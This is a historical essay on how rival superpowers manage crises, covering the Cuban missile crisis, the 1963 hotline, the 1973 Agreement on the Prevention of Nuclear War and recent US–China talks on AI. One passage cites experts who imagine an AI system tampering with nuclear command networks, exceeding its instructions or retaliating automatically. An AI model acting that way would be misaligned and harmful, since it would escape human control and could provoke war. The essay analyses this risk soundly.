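# Crisis-management duties between rival superpowers, from the 1963 hotline to US–China AI agreements

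## Why rival superpowers began to manage crises together

Crisis management between great powers means keeping a confrontation from becoming a war that neither side chose. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept that this was partly a shared task. They set up a hotline, a permanent direct link between governments reserved for urgent messages. They also promised to warn each other about certain dangerous events, agreed how their warships should behave near each other, and gave up some weapons. Each promise created a joint duty, which is something two rivals are each bound to do, alone or together, to avoid a catastrophe neither wants. The United States and China have more recently begun to make similar promises about nuclear launch and artificial intelligence (AI).

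The two Cold War powers were still enemies when they began to manage crises together. *Ukraine war*, a piece by the German broadcaster DW, attributes the first step to shock at how close they had come to disaster in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During that crisis, both governments found that they could not talk to each other quickly and did not fully control their own forces.

### Messages that took half a day

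In the autumn of 1962, American reconnaissance planes photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet forces were secretly installing nuclear missiles. According to the U.S. State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, some of President John F. Kennedy's advisers, including all the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike followed by an invasion. On 22 October Kennedy instead ordered a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. He also wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanding that he remove the missile bases. For the next six days the two men bargained largely by letter.

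Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), which opened the way to a settlement, took eleven and a half hours to get from the US embassy in Moscow to the White House. Khrushchev offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade, which would end the need for Soviet military specialists on the island. A messenger brought the letter to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. local time, or 9:43 a.m. in Washington, and the White House received the text at 9:15 that evening. The embassy's telegram is marked 7 p.m., a little over two hours after the letter arrived, so translation caused less of the delay than encoding, transmission and handling in Washington, which took about nine hours.

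Other accounts give similar figures. Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013) puts the delay at more than twelve hours, and 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* gives six hours as typical for an official message. According to *Did the U.S. President Ever Actually Have a ‘Big Red Phone’* (2022), from the popular-history site Today I Found Out, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, relied on a bicycle courier to take his urgent cables to the nearest Western Union office.

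Half a day was enough time for the Soviet terms to change. On 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the letter, Radio Moscow broadcast a second message demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. American officials now had two offers and no quick way to ask which one stood. Kennedy answered the first. His reply went out that evening simultaneously by cable to Moscow, by hand to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and to the press, according to the heading of the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962).

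Khrushchev's acceptance on 28 October also came by radio. Moscow expected the diplomatic copy to be slow, so it broadcast the same text, hoping American listeners would pick it up. CIA's *Message from Moscow* describes how the agency's monitoring service, working with British partners, translated the broadcast and got it to the White House before the official version. The broadcast began at about 9 a.m. Washington time. When the White House released Kennedy's answer at 4:35 p.m., he was still waiting for the official text, and he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that he was replying to the broadcast.

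Radio was fast but public. Leaders find it harder to drop a demand they have broadcast, and some bargains can only be made in secret. The settlement included a private American assurance about the missiles in Turkey, which Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, gave to Dobrynin in person. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the first authoritative admission of a deal from the US side came only in 1989, when Theodore Sorensen, a former Kennedy speechwriter, conceded that he had cut the reference to it from Robert Kennedy's memoir.

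Go-betweens filled some of the gap, with mixed results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John Scali Has Lunch, Khrushchev Writes JFK, Castro Writes Khrushchev* recounts how the KGB's station chief, working under cover as a Soviet embassy official, telephoned the television reporter John Scali on 26 October. US officials believed the terms the two men discussed were a Kremlin offer. The KGB man later said that Moscow had not sent him and that the idea was Scali's.

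Slow cables were only part of the problem. Khrushchev's son Sergei argued in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved the World* that neither his father nor Kennedy could judge how his decisions would look from the other capital, because each reasoned from his own country's habits. A faster line would have carried those misjudgements sooner, but it would also have let each man ask what the other meant.

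### Why deterrence was not enough

Deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by ensuring that it would lose more than it could gain. Both leaders understood this. Khrushchev assured Kennedy that Moscow knew any attack would bring a response in kind, and added that "you too will receive the same that you hurl against us". But deterrence works when a leader chooses deliberately, has the facts, and controls his forces. War can also start in other ways, and at least four of them were possible in the last days of October.

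One danger was an accident. On 27 October 1962, Captain Charles Maultsby strayed into Soviet airspace in an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, ran out of fuel and glided home to Alaska, as Unredacted's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) recounts. In his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev asked whether Soviet forces, then at combat readiness, might easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, and wrote that this could have pushed Moscow to "a fateful step". Kennedy later told him that the pilot had made a navigational error.

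Misreading happens when one side sees a real act but gets its meaning wrong. The case that came closest to disaster happened at sea. Four Soviet diesel submarines, each carrying a nuclear-armed torpedo, sailed for Cuba on 1 October. US warships hunted them and dropped small practice depth charges to signal them to surface. On the night of 27 October one submarine, B-59, surfaced to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard and later described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, destroyers cutting across the submarine's path and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire.

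What happened next has to be pieced together from testimony, which the National Security Archive (2022) has collected. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

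The evidence for this is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Ketov was not on board, and none of the other officers who confirm the order saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov, in his only known public account, spoke hypothetically, saying that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and assumed he was at war. In the version given by Vadim Orlov, B-59's radio-intercept officer, and printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), Captain Savitsky's outburst came before the submarine surfaced, and he controlled his temper after consulting two fellow officers. In all of these versions, a man with a nuclear weapon had reason to think he was under attack, and the Americans above him did not know how close he had come to using it.

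Fear can also start a war through pre-emption, which means striking first because you believe the other side is about to strike. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, expected an American invasion within days. On the night of 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that if it came, the Soviet Union must not give the United States the chance to strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev took this as a proposal to strike first and rejected it.

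Finally, a government can lose control of its own forces, or of its machines. Also on 27 October, a missile crew in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers had ordered the attack without authority from Moscow. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Dobrynin’s Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Robert Kennedy told him that night that the American military was demanding permission to "respond to fire with fire". President Kennedy's advisers had no way of knowing that Khrushchev had not chosen to escalate.

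### Fear, precaution and the first blow

Castro's letter was extreme, but the reasoning behind it is fairly ordinary. It begins with what scholars call the security dilemma, in which a state takes steps to make itself safer, these make its rival less safe, the rival responds in kind, and both end up more exposed than before. Khrushchev gave Kennedy a simple example. A cannon that guards a fortified area is defensive, he wrote, but the same cannon massed with troops clears the way for an assault. Khrushchev was defending his own conduct, and Kennedy had every reason to distrust missiles that had arrived in secret. Still, Khrushchev was right that the same weapon can serve defense or attack, so a rival can't determine a state's intentions from its weapons alone.

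A crisis speeds the process up. On 26 October the United States increased its low-level flights over Cuba to one every two hours, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, from the educational site JFK: The Last Speech. The flights let Washington watch the missile sites, but gunners on the ground could as easily have taken them for the last survey before an air strike. Khrushchev compared the two leaders to men pulling on the ends of a knotted rope, who might tighten the knot until neither had the strength to untie it.

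Whether such fear ends in war depends a good deal on what a first strike would achieve. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war. Suppose this stability is missing, so that a country would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, and nothing if peace held. Let *p* be the chance, as its leaders see it, that the rival is about to attack. Waiting then brings an average loss of 100 × *p*, while striking brings a certain loss of 60, so striking looks better once *p* passes 0.6.

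If the rival's missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, so that striking first would cut the loss to 20, the threshold drops to 0.2 and a one-in-four suspicion is enough. If striking first saves nothing, because the rival could do the full damage in return, the threshold rises to 1, and even leaders who feel certain of war gain nothing by starting it. The rival is making the same calculation, and each side raises its estimate of *p* because it knows the other is tempted. Two governments that would both prefer peace can therefore frighten each other past the threshold. The numbers are invented and real leaders do not calculate like this, but the comparison explains why a weapon can be dangerous in a crisis even when its owner has no wish to use it.

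### Which tool answers which danger

Each of the four routes calls for a different remedy, and each remedy has gaps.

| Route to war | Tool that fits it | Where the tool falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | A notification duty: a promise to tell the other side about a defined kind of event, before or soon after it happens | The government must know about the accident itself, and be willing to admit it |
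| Misreading | A hotline for leaders; rules of conduct, meaning agreed limits on how forces behave when they meet, for captains and pilots | A hotline can go unanswered or carry a lie; rules cover only the encounters their drafters foresaw |
| Pre-emption out of fear | Limits on weapons that reward striking first | Each side needs some way to check that the other complies |
| Loss of control | Human control: a requirement that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision | People also act without orders, as the officers in Cuba did |

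With a hotline in October 1962, Khrushchev's letter of the 26th could have reached Kennedy most of a day sooner, and Kennedy could have explained Maultsby's U-2 flight within minutes. A hotline would not have helped with the Soviet submarine B-59, because the decision there was up to a captain on the conning tower. Reducing that danger required rules that both navies knew beforehand.

Hotlines and notices belong to a wider class, confidence-building measures: agreed practices that make a rival's actions easier to read without limiting its weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that such measures are voluntary and non-binding, which makes them easier to agree than arms control and easier to ignore. The main agreements, of both sorts, came in this order:

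- **1963:** Washington and Moscow agree to set up a hotline, which opens on 30 August.
- **1971:** They promise to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents and unexplained incidents.
- **May 1972:** They sign the Incidents at Sea agreement, with rules for ships and aircraft that meet, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limits defences against missiles.
- **1998 and 2008:** The United States and China agree to hold regular talks on military safety at sea, and later to link their defence ministries by telephone.
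- **November 2024:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **September 2026:** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agree on a channel for AI incidents, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced under the administration's own term, "super intelligence".

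The last two entries reflect a newer worry, that advanced AI could itself set off a crisis. American and Chinese specialists quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that if an AI system tampered with one side's nuclear command network, or began a cyber operation against its armed forces, leaders there might have only minutes to judge whether their rival had ordered an attack. They would struggle to tell whether the system had malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions. One of the specialists, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, describes a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity and a rival that mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Neither government has endorsed the specialists' proposals, but officials on both sides share the concern. China's disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting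 in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the new dialogue with Beijing was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 5 December, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, called for crisis hotlines with China, as *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reported. Earlier that week the British prime minister had told Parliament that AI tools enabled an attack on the country's benefits system, which is evidence that AI already helps intruders, but not yet that it can cause a crisis between nuclear powers.

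## Deciding what rivals owe each other, and on what grounds

A hotline is of little use if one government sees no reason to use it, and every tool of crisis management depends on some view of what rivals owe each other. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote their view down in two documents during détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972 and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the two superpowers had to decide what these documents required of them.

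### What Nixon and Brezhnev signed

The Basic Principles consist of twelve short paragraphs. Malik and Bush (1972) sent them to the UN Security Council on behalf of the two governments in *Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*. The two sides promise to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and prevent nuclear war, and to "always exercise restraint" towards each other. They also recognise that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" are inconsistent with these aims. Taken literally, this would have ended the Cold War, since almost anything a superpower did for an ally was a gain at the other's expense. The next paragraph gives the two countries, along with the other permanent members of the Security Council, a "special responsibility" to do everything in their power to prevent conflicts that would raise international tension.

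Georgy Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States, took the text seriously, describing it in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations* as a statement of international legal principles. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* gives a harsher account, in which Soviet officials drafted a grandiose declaration, the Americans accepted it almost unchanged, and its language hid the interests that divided them.

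The 1973 agreement is firmer. In Article I of the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974), the two sides agree to act so as to avoid military confrontations, and to exclude nuclear war between them or between either of them and any other country. Under Article II, each side will "proceed from the premise" that it will not threaten or use force against the other, the other's allies or any other country "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". Each government judges those circumstances for itself, which leaves it a good deal of room. The preamble refers back to the Basic Principles, but the agreement does not repeat their words about unilateral advantage.

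Article IV is the part of the agreement that a government can clearly keep or break. It applies if relations between the two powers, or between one of them and a third country, appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, or if a dispute between other countries appears to carry a risk of nuclear war involving either power. The two then "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk. Because an appearance of risk is enough, the duty can begin before anyone has fired a shot. But the article does not specify how much risk counts, who decides that it has appeared, or what a government must disclose during the consultations.

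Under the remaining articles, each side can choose whether to tell the UN and its allies how the consultations are going, and nothing in the agreement affects the right of self-defence, the UN Charter, or obligations to allies and other countries. The agreement has unlimited duration and no withdrawal clause.

The signatories valued the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War very differently. That summer the American journalist Robert Kleiman, in *The Real Question…Europe's Security* (1973), quoted Brezhnev's spokesman calling it one of the most significant agreements in contemporary international relations, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saying "It does not mean a hell of a lot." Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, first gave the impression that it was non-binding and then tried to explain that impression away. The State Department's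 own summary, *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973), describes the two sides as "committed to consult", and Washington registered the text with the UN in February 1974. Moscow had the stronger legal argument, though making a vague promise binding does little to strengthen it.

### Four grounds for the duty

A government in a crisis could have four reasons to consult an enemy that has just deceived it. It may have promised to do so, or consulting may serve its own interest. A nuclear war would kill people who had no part in the quarrel. Other states may also treat the government as a great power and expect it to behave like one. These reasons can all support the same phone call, but they support different responses when something goes wrong.

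| Ground | To whom a government owes the duty | Does it lapse when the rival breaks it? | Does it outlive the treaty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A promise | The rival that received it | Yes, if the breach is serious | No |
| Its own interest | Its own people, if anyone | Only if the breach changes what is prudent | Yes, while the danger lasts |
| The wrong of exposing others to catastrophe | Everyone in harm's way, including neutral countries | No | Yes |
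| A role that other states recognise | The states that recognise it | No, though a government can lose the role | Yes, while recognition lasts |

A promise gives the rival something definite to complain about, but it is fragile. The law of treaties generally lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other party, and a state may also withdraw where the terms allow it, as the United States did from the ABM Treaty in 2002. If a promise were the only ground for the duty to talk, one serious deception in a crisis could release both sides from that duty.

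Self-interest is a more reliable ground for these duties. Kleiman notes that Moscow consulted Washington at the start of the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, six years before any agreement required it. But leaders disagree about what their interests are, and a leader who thinks he can win a confrontation will see less reason to defuse it.

The argument from harm to others starts from the statement in the preamble to the 1973 US–Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for mankind". It is wrong to impose a grave risk on people who have neither agreed to it nor done anything to deserve it, and a nuclear war between two countries would put people in neighbouring countries and many others further off at such risk. If one rival breaks an agreement, the other still has the same duties to those people, because they had no part in the breach.

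This argument may also rule out nuclear deterrence. If exposing bystanders to catastrophe is wrong, deterrence looks wrong too, because it works by keeping catastrophe possible. A defender of deterrence can answer that if one side gave it up alone, war might become more likely, leaving bystanders worse off. That seems a fair answer, but it means that the argument requires governments to lower the danger without specifying how. After a breach, a government might be right to stop trusting what its rival says, but it would still have to look for another way to lower the danger.

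The role is the least familiar ground and the closest to the words "special responsibility". Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, set it out in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). In his account, great powers are strong states that other states, and their own leaders and people, see as having special rights and duties. They contribute to international order partly by managing their relations with each other. This includes avoiding crises, for instance by keeping out of areas the rival cares most about, and controlling those that break out. Articles I and IV of the 1973 agreement make much the same distinction between avoiding crises and controlling them.

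Bull did not assume that great powers would manage crises well, since he knew that they sometimes provoke them to win a diplomatic victory. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a reassessment forty years on, lists among his lasting insights that great powers can undermine world order as well as sustain it.

### Are these duties, or only interests?

Realists, who explain what states do by their power and interests, would say that the duties in the table explain little. No authority can enforce them on two superpowers. Each will consult only when it is useful, so calling this a duty adds nothing to the explanation. Realists can still accept that rivals follow rules. *Superpower Ethics* (Hoffmann, 1987) described agreed rules of US–Soviet conduct, backed by nuclear deterrence, that preserved order by embracing the competition. On the realist view, a superpower follows such rules only because breaking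 them is dangerous.

A duty can grow out of an interest. A merchant signs a contract for profit, but the contract obliges him to deliver the goods even if the price rises the next day and he would rather keep them. Governments in a nuclear crisis are often in a similar position, with a lasting interest in avoiding war and a passing one in rescuing a client state or looking firm. A promise made in calmer times gives them another reason to act on the lasting interest, and lets the rival plan on it.

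A realist will point out that the merchant can be sued. That is a reason to expect states to break promises more often than merchants do, but it doesn't show that the states made no promise. The realist has a stronger case against a promise so loose that a government can always claim to be keeping it, because such a promise can never require a government to act against its interests. The words on unilateral advantage are nearly that loose. Article IV is much more definite, so the useful test is whether it ever led a government to do something it would not otherwise have done.

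### The October war

On 23 June 1973, the day after the signing, Brezhnev kept Nixon and Kissinger up late at Nixon's house in California. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified American records with commentary, describes the conversation. Brezhnev said that war might break out in the Middle East unless the two powers pushed for negotiations, and he wanted them to agree on principles, including Israeli withdrawal from Arab territory. Nixon called the matter urgent but would decide nothing that evening. Kissinger noted privately that it was typical of the Soviets to spring this on them. Quandt (2023), who handled the Middle East on Kissinger's staff, calls Brezhnev's efforts to warn against the war ineffectual.

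The Soviets did not know in June what Egypt had planned, but by October they knew a good deal. On 3 October the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, told the Soviet ambassador in Cairo that war was imminent, although Moscow learned the timing only on the morning of the 6th. These details come from a suspected Soviet intelligence officer who talked to American diplomats. Burr could not confirm all of them, but they fit what happened next. By 4 October the Soviets were flying their advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria without telling Washington why.

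American analysts saw the evacuation and thought a quarrel between Moscow and the Arabs was the more likely explanation. When officials met in Washington on the morning of the attack, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger assumed Israel had started the fighting, according to the Defense Department's official history.

It is debatable whether Moscow's silence broke the agreement. Article IV applied only if a war between Egypt and Israel appeared to risk nuclear war involving one of the superpowers. Soviet leaders expected the Arabs to lose a conventional war and could say they saw no such risk, but Brezhnev's own warnings in June make that hard to accept. Article VI gave them a better defence because it left obligations to other countries untouched, and the Soviet Union had a friendship treaty with Egypt. A warning to Washington would probably have reached Israel quickly and deprived Egypt of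 surprise. It might have let Kissinger prevent the war, or led Israel to strike first. The agreement gave no guidance on what a superpower should do when a friendly country was planning an attack.

Once the war had begun, the two governments consulted readily. Kissinger, now secretary of state, telephoned Ambassador Dobrynin on the first morning. On 19 October, with Egypt's army in trouble, Brezhnev asked Nixon to send Kissinger to Moscow, and by the 22nd the Security Council had adopted the cease-fire resolution the two sides drafted there. This was close to what Article IV required. But Kissinger also used the talks to give Israel time to advance. He repeatedly told the Soviets he had to check with Nixon, and he told his UN ambassador to "proceed at a deliberate pace". In Israel on the way home, he assured Prime Minister Golda Meir that Washington would not protest violently if her forces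 moved "during the night while I'm flying". Israeli forces kept advancing after the cease-fire took effect and encircled Egypt's Third Army.

Brezhnev's hotline message (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973) reached Washington at 12:36 p.m. on 23 October, and Nixon replied 34 minutes later. The exchange settled very little. Brezhnev had begun to suspect that Kissinger had made a private deal in Israel, and his suspicion was close to the truth.

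The letter that caused the alert came at about 10 p.m. the next night. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) appealed to the two powers' understanding "to act jointly" and proposed that they send troops to Egypt together to enforce the cease-fire. If Washington would not, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". According to the former Soviet official Victor Israelyan, Brezhnev added that sentence himself to put pressure on the Americans. Israelyan said that nobody in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, meant to send troops or expected a military reaction.

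Kissinger and other senior officials met that night without Nixon, who was absorbed in the Watergate scandal. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he had asked for the meeting and for a firm reaction, but Burr finds that Nixon did not see the letter until the next day. At 11:41 p.m. Admiral Moorer ordered American forces to DEFCON III, the highest peacetime alert for nuclear units. Officials later alerted an airborne division and sent more aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean, where the American and Soviet fleets were already facing each other.

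A written answer reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., six hours after the alert order, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. The answer, sent in Nixon's name, rejected sending joint troops and warned that unilateral action would violate the Basic Principles and Article II. It did not mention the principle against seeking unilateral advantage. Burr thinks this omission is significant because neither government was following that principle.

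The Americans had a case, because Brezhnev had threatened to put troops into a war zone and Soviet transport planes seemed to be getting ready to fly to Egypt. American intelligence had also detected a Soviet ship that it suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt, as the news agency JTA reported when the CIA released its briefings for Nixon. That November, Kissinger said there was no confirmed evidence of such weapons in Egypt.

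But the more seriously officials took these signs, the more clearly Article IV applied. The obvious question for Moscow was what "appropriate steps" meant. Kissinger had spoken to Dobrynin earlier that evening, yet the Americans raised the readiness of their nuclear forces before they answered the letter, and Dobrynin learned of the alert from the radio. Quandt, who read the letter as a bluff, later said that "we wanted to teach him a lesson". In judging a duty to consult, the order of events matters more than the number of messages, because a government that moves its forces and explains afterwards has informed its rival but not consulted it.

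Moscow could have made this complaint. Its ambassador, Dobrynin (1973), in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, advised his government to invoke Article IV publicly and demand the reasons for the alert, partly for propaganda, so that no one would think Moscow had yielded to pressure. But Brezhnev's reply, which Dobrynin (1973) copied into his journal in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, contains nothing about Article IV or the alert. In it, Brezhnev reported that he had sent 70 observers to Cairo and offered to have them work with the Americans.

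Brezhnev did not complain about the alert until 26 October. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon quoted the threat back to him and said that Washington had taken it seriously. By then the Security Council had created a UN force without troops from the permanent members, and Kissinger was pressing Israel hard to let food and medicine through to the Third Army.

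Historians have since moved away from the idea that Moscow planned a showdown. Sergey Radchenko, whose argument appears in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*, blames bad crisis management. Much of the episode supports the realist view. Each government took advantage where it could, Washington cited the agreement mainly to accuse Moscow, and it is hard to identify anything either side did because of Article IV. Yet by 25 October each had grounds to say that the other had broken its word, and neither acted as if this released it from the duty to talk. If that duty had rested on the promise alone, it would have lapsed then. Fear of war would explain why they kept talking, but so would a sense of what they owed everyone else, and the records are not enough to tell the two motives apart.

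### The charge of condominium

Some countries that a nuclear war would have harmed did not welcome the superpowers' efforts to prevent one. They saw the start of a condominium, joint rule by two great powers in which other states have no say. China made a version of this charge in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. In a statement on 31 July, the Chinese government called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly. The complaint had some merit. China was a little over a year from its first test, and the ban restricted countries that had already tested in the atmosphere much less than one that had not yet begun.

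In 1973 China objected again, and Kleiman found the same hostility in Western Europe and Japan. China had particular reason to worry because in July 1970 Soviet negotiators had proposed that the two superpowers act together against any "provocative" step by another nuclear power, and jointly punish the guilty party if they were too late to prevent it. China was the evident target. Washington refused at once and told its allies, but the Soviets kept proposing milder versions until one became the 1973 agreement. After the signing, the Soviets began inviting other governments to join. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* warned Kissinger that the invitations might be designed to isolate Beijing, and recommended telling Moscow that the agreement was purely bilateral.

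The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War worried America's allies. West German ministers asked whether Washington would now have to consult Moscow before defending them. Kissinger answered that Article VI left alliances unaffected and that Article IV restrained diplomacy before a war, not conduct during one. After visiting Washington, the West German defence minister said that an Eastern attack on any NATO member would void the agreement. French officials remembered that the United States had refused Charles de Gaulle's request for a similar right of consultation for France and Britain.

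The texts contain a fair answer to the charge. In the Basic Principles, the two powers disclaim "any special rights or advantages in world affairs", recognise the sovereign equality of all states, and attribute the same special responsibility to the other permanent members of the Security Council, which by 1972 included China. Article II of the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War forbids force against third countries as well as against each other, and Kissinger argued that a Soviet attack on China would be inconsistent with it. Kleiman doubted that this would restrain Moscow, which could consult Washington shortly before attacking and then claim it was free to act. Still, a duty to be careful with nuclear weapons gives the two powers no authority over other countries, and China lost nothing when they promised each other not to start a nuclear war.

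That answer covers what the superpowers promised each other, but not what their leaders tried to do with the promise. On 20 October 1973, while Kissinger was in Moscow, Nixon instructed him to seek a Middle East settlement that the two powers would impose on both sides. Four days later Brezhnev proposed the joint expedition to Egypt. Within a week, each leader had suggested something quite like the condominium that China complained of. Kissinger ignored Nixon's instruction, and in the press conference that JTA's *Kissinger* reported, he ruled out both a joint force and a unilateral one. He wanted Moscow out of the peace process more than he wanted to defend small states, and told Nixon on 1 November that "de facto we are trying to reduce their influence".

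Sadat himself had asked for American and Soviet troops. If they had come at Egypt's request and with the Security Council's authority, "joint rule" would have been a poor description. But Israel had not asked for troops, and it resented the cease-fire as a superpower dictate. Two rivals can promise to warn and consult each other without anyone's permission, but whether they should act together on someone else's territory depends partly on the consent of the people who live there.

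The superpowers continued to speak for other countries after the war. In November 1974, President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok and told him that their countries had "a great responsibility" to prevent nuclear war. According to the record in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Ford turned almost at once to getting the "laggards" to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. China, which already had them, was among the countries that had not signed.

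By 1980 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and détente was over. In *The Great Irresponsibles*, Bull had come to doubt that either superpower was still fit for the role he had described. A great power can lose that role if other states stop accepting it. But losing it does not reduce the danger to those states, or what the two governments owe them because of that danger.

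## Setting up a direct line and duties to warn: the 1963 hotline

When Nixon and Brezhnev promised in 1973 to consult urgently, their governments already had a direct link for doing so. American and Soviet diplomats had signed a short memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 creating the link "for use in time of emergency". The Federation of American Scientists' (FAS's) *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) imposes few duties. Each government must look after the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and deliver messages promptly to its own leader. Neither side promised to use the link, answer messages, or be truthful in them.

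Both governments had proposed something like the hotline before the Cuban missile crisis. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history, traces the idea to their rival 1962 plans for general disarmament. It had little chance as part of those plans because the two sides disagreed about so much else. In December 1962 the Americans proposed the link separately. They suggested reserving it for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but thought it unwise to list every qualifying situation in advance. The White House (1963) called the resulting agreement "a limited but practical step".

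### How the link worked

The 1963 hotline carried typed messages between teleprinters, machines that print at one end what an operator types at the other. The red telephone of popular legend never existed. Text is slower than speech and loses the tone of voice, but it gives both governments the same words and lets a leader's advisers argue over the reply before it is sent. On the telephone, a leader has to respond at once, through an interpreter, and the two sides may later disagree about what he said.

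Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each government translated the messages it received. To make this possible, Moscow gave Washington four sets of teleprinters that used the Cyrillic alphabet, and Washington gave Moscow four sets that used the Latin alphabet. If a phrase in a translation looked odd, the recipient could check it against the original.

The United States also supplied encoding machines for the Soviet terminal, and Moscow paid for them. Each government prepared the tapes that held the key to its own messages and gave them to the other's embassy, so American tapes went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and from there to Moscow. The coding made messages hard for outsiders to read or forge, but a correctly coded message proved only that it came from the other government's terminal, not that the leader had written it.

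Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. If the cable failed, operators had to be able to switch promptly to a radio circuit through Tangier. In Moscow the line ended in the Kremlin, near Khrushchev's office, according to an August 1963 news report, *Moscow Washington hot line up and running*. The American terminal was in the Pentagon and was connected to the White House Situation Room.

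An emergency line can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed, so the operators had to send test messages. They exchanged tests in August 1963 before the two governments declared the line in working order. After that, it carried only tests and an annual exchange of New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*.

### Six days in June 1967

Israel opened the Six-Day War on the morning of 5 June 1967 by attacking Egyptian airfields. The Soviet Union armed and backed Egypt and Syria, the United States was Israel's most important supporter, and both superpowers had warships in the Mediterranean. At 7:47 a.m. Washington time, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent what the U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note* identifies as the hotline's first substantive message. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages by the end of the war.

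Kosygin began by asking whether Johnson was standing by the machine. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, telephoned Johnson to ask how to answer. Johnson wanted to know what the Soviets would do next, but McNamara had no idea. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a copy of the published American records, Johnson had a translation at 8:15 and his reply reached Moscow at 8:59, 72 minutes after Moscow began sending Kosygin's message. In 1962 a single letter had taken half a day. Johnson could reply this quickly only because he worked from a rough translation, as the official one was not ready until 10:08.

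Kosygin wrote that all great powers had a duty to stop the fighting and asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel. In *159. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson accepted this duty in almost the same words, calling it "the duty of all great states." The Americans had already told Moscow in an interim message that Israel had promised them not to start hostilities. This gave the Soviets some reason to believe that the Americans had not planned the attack.

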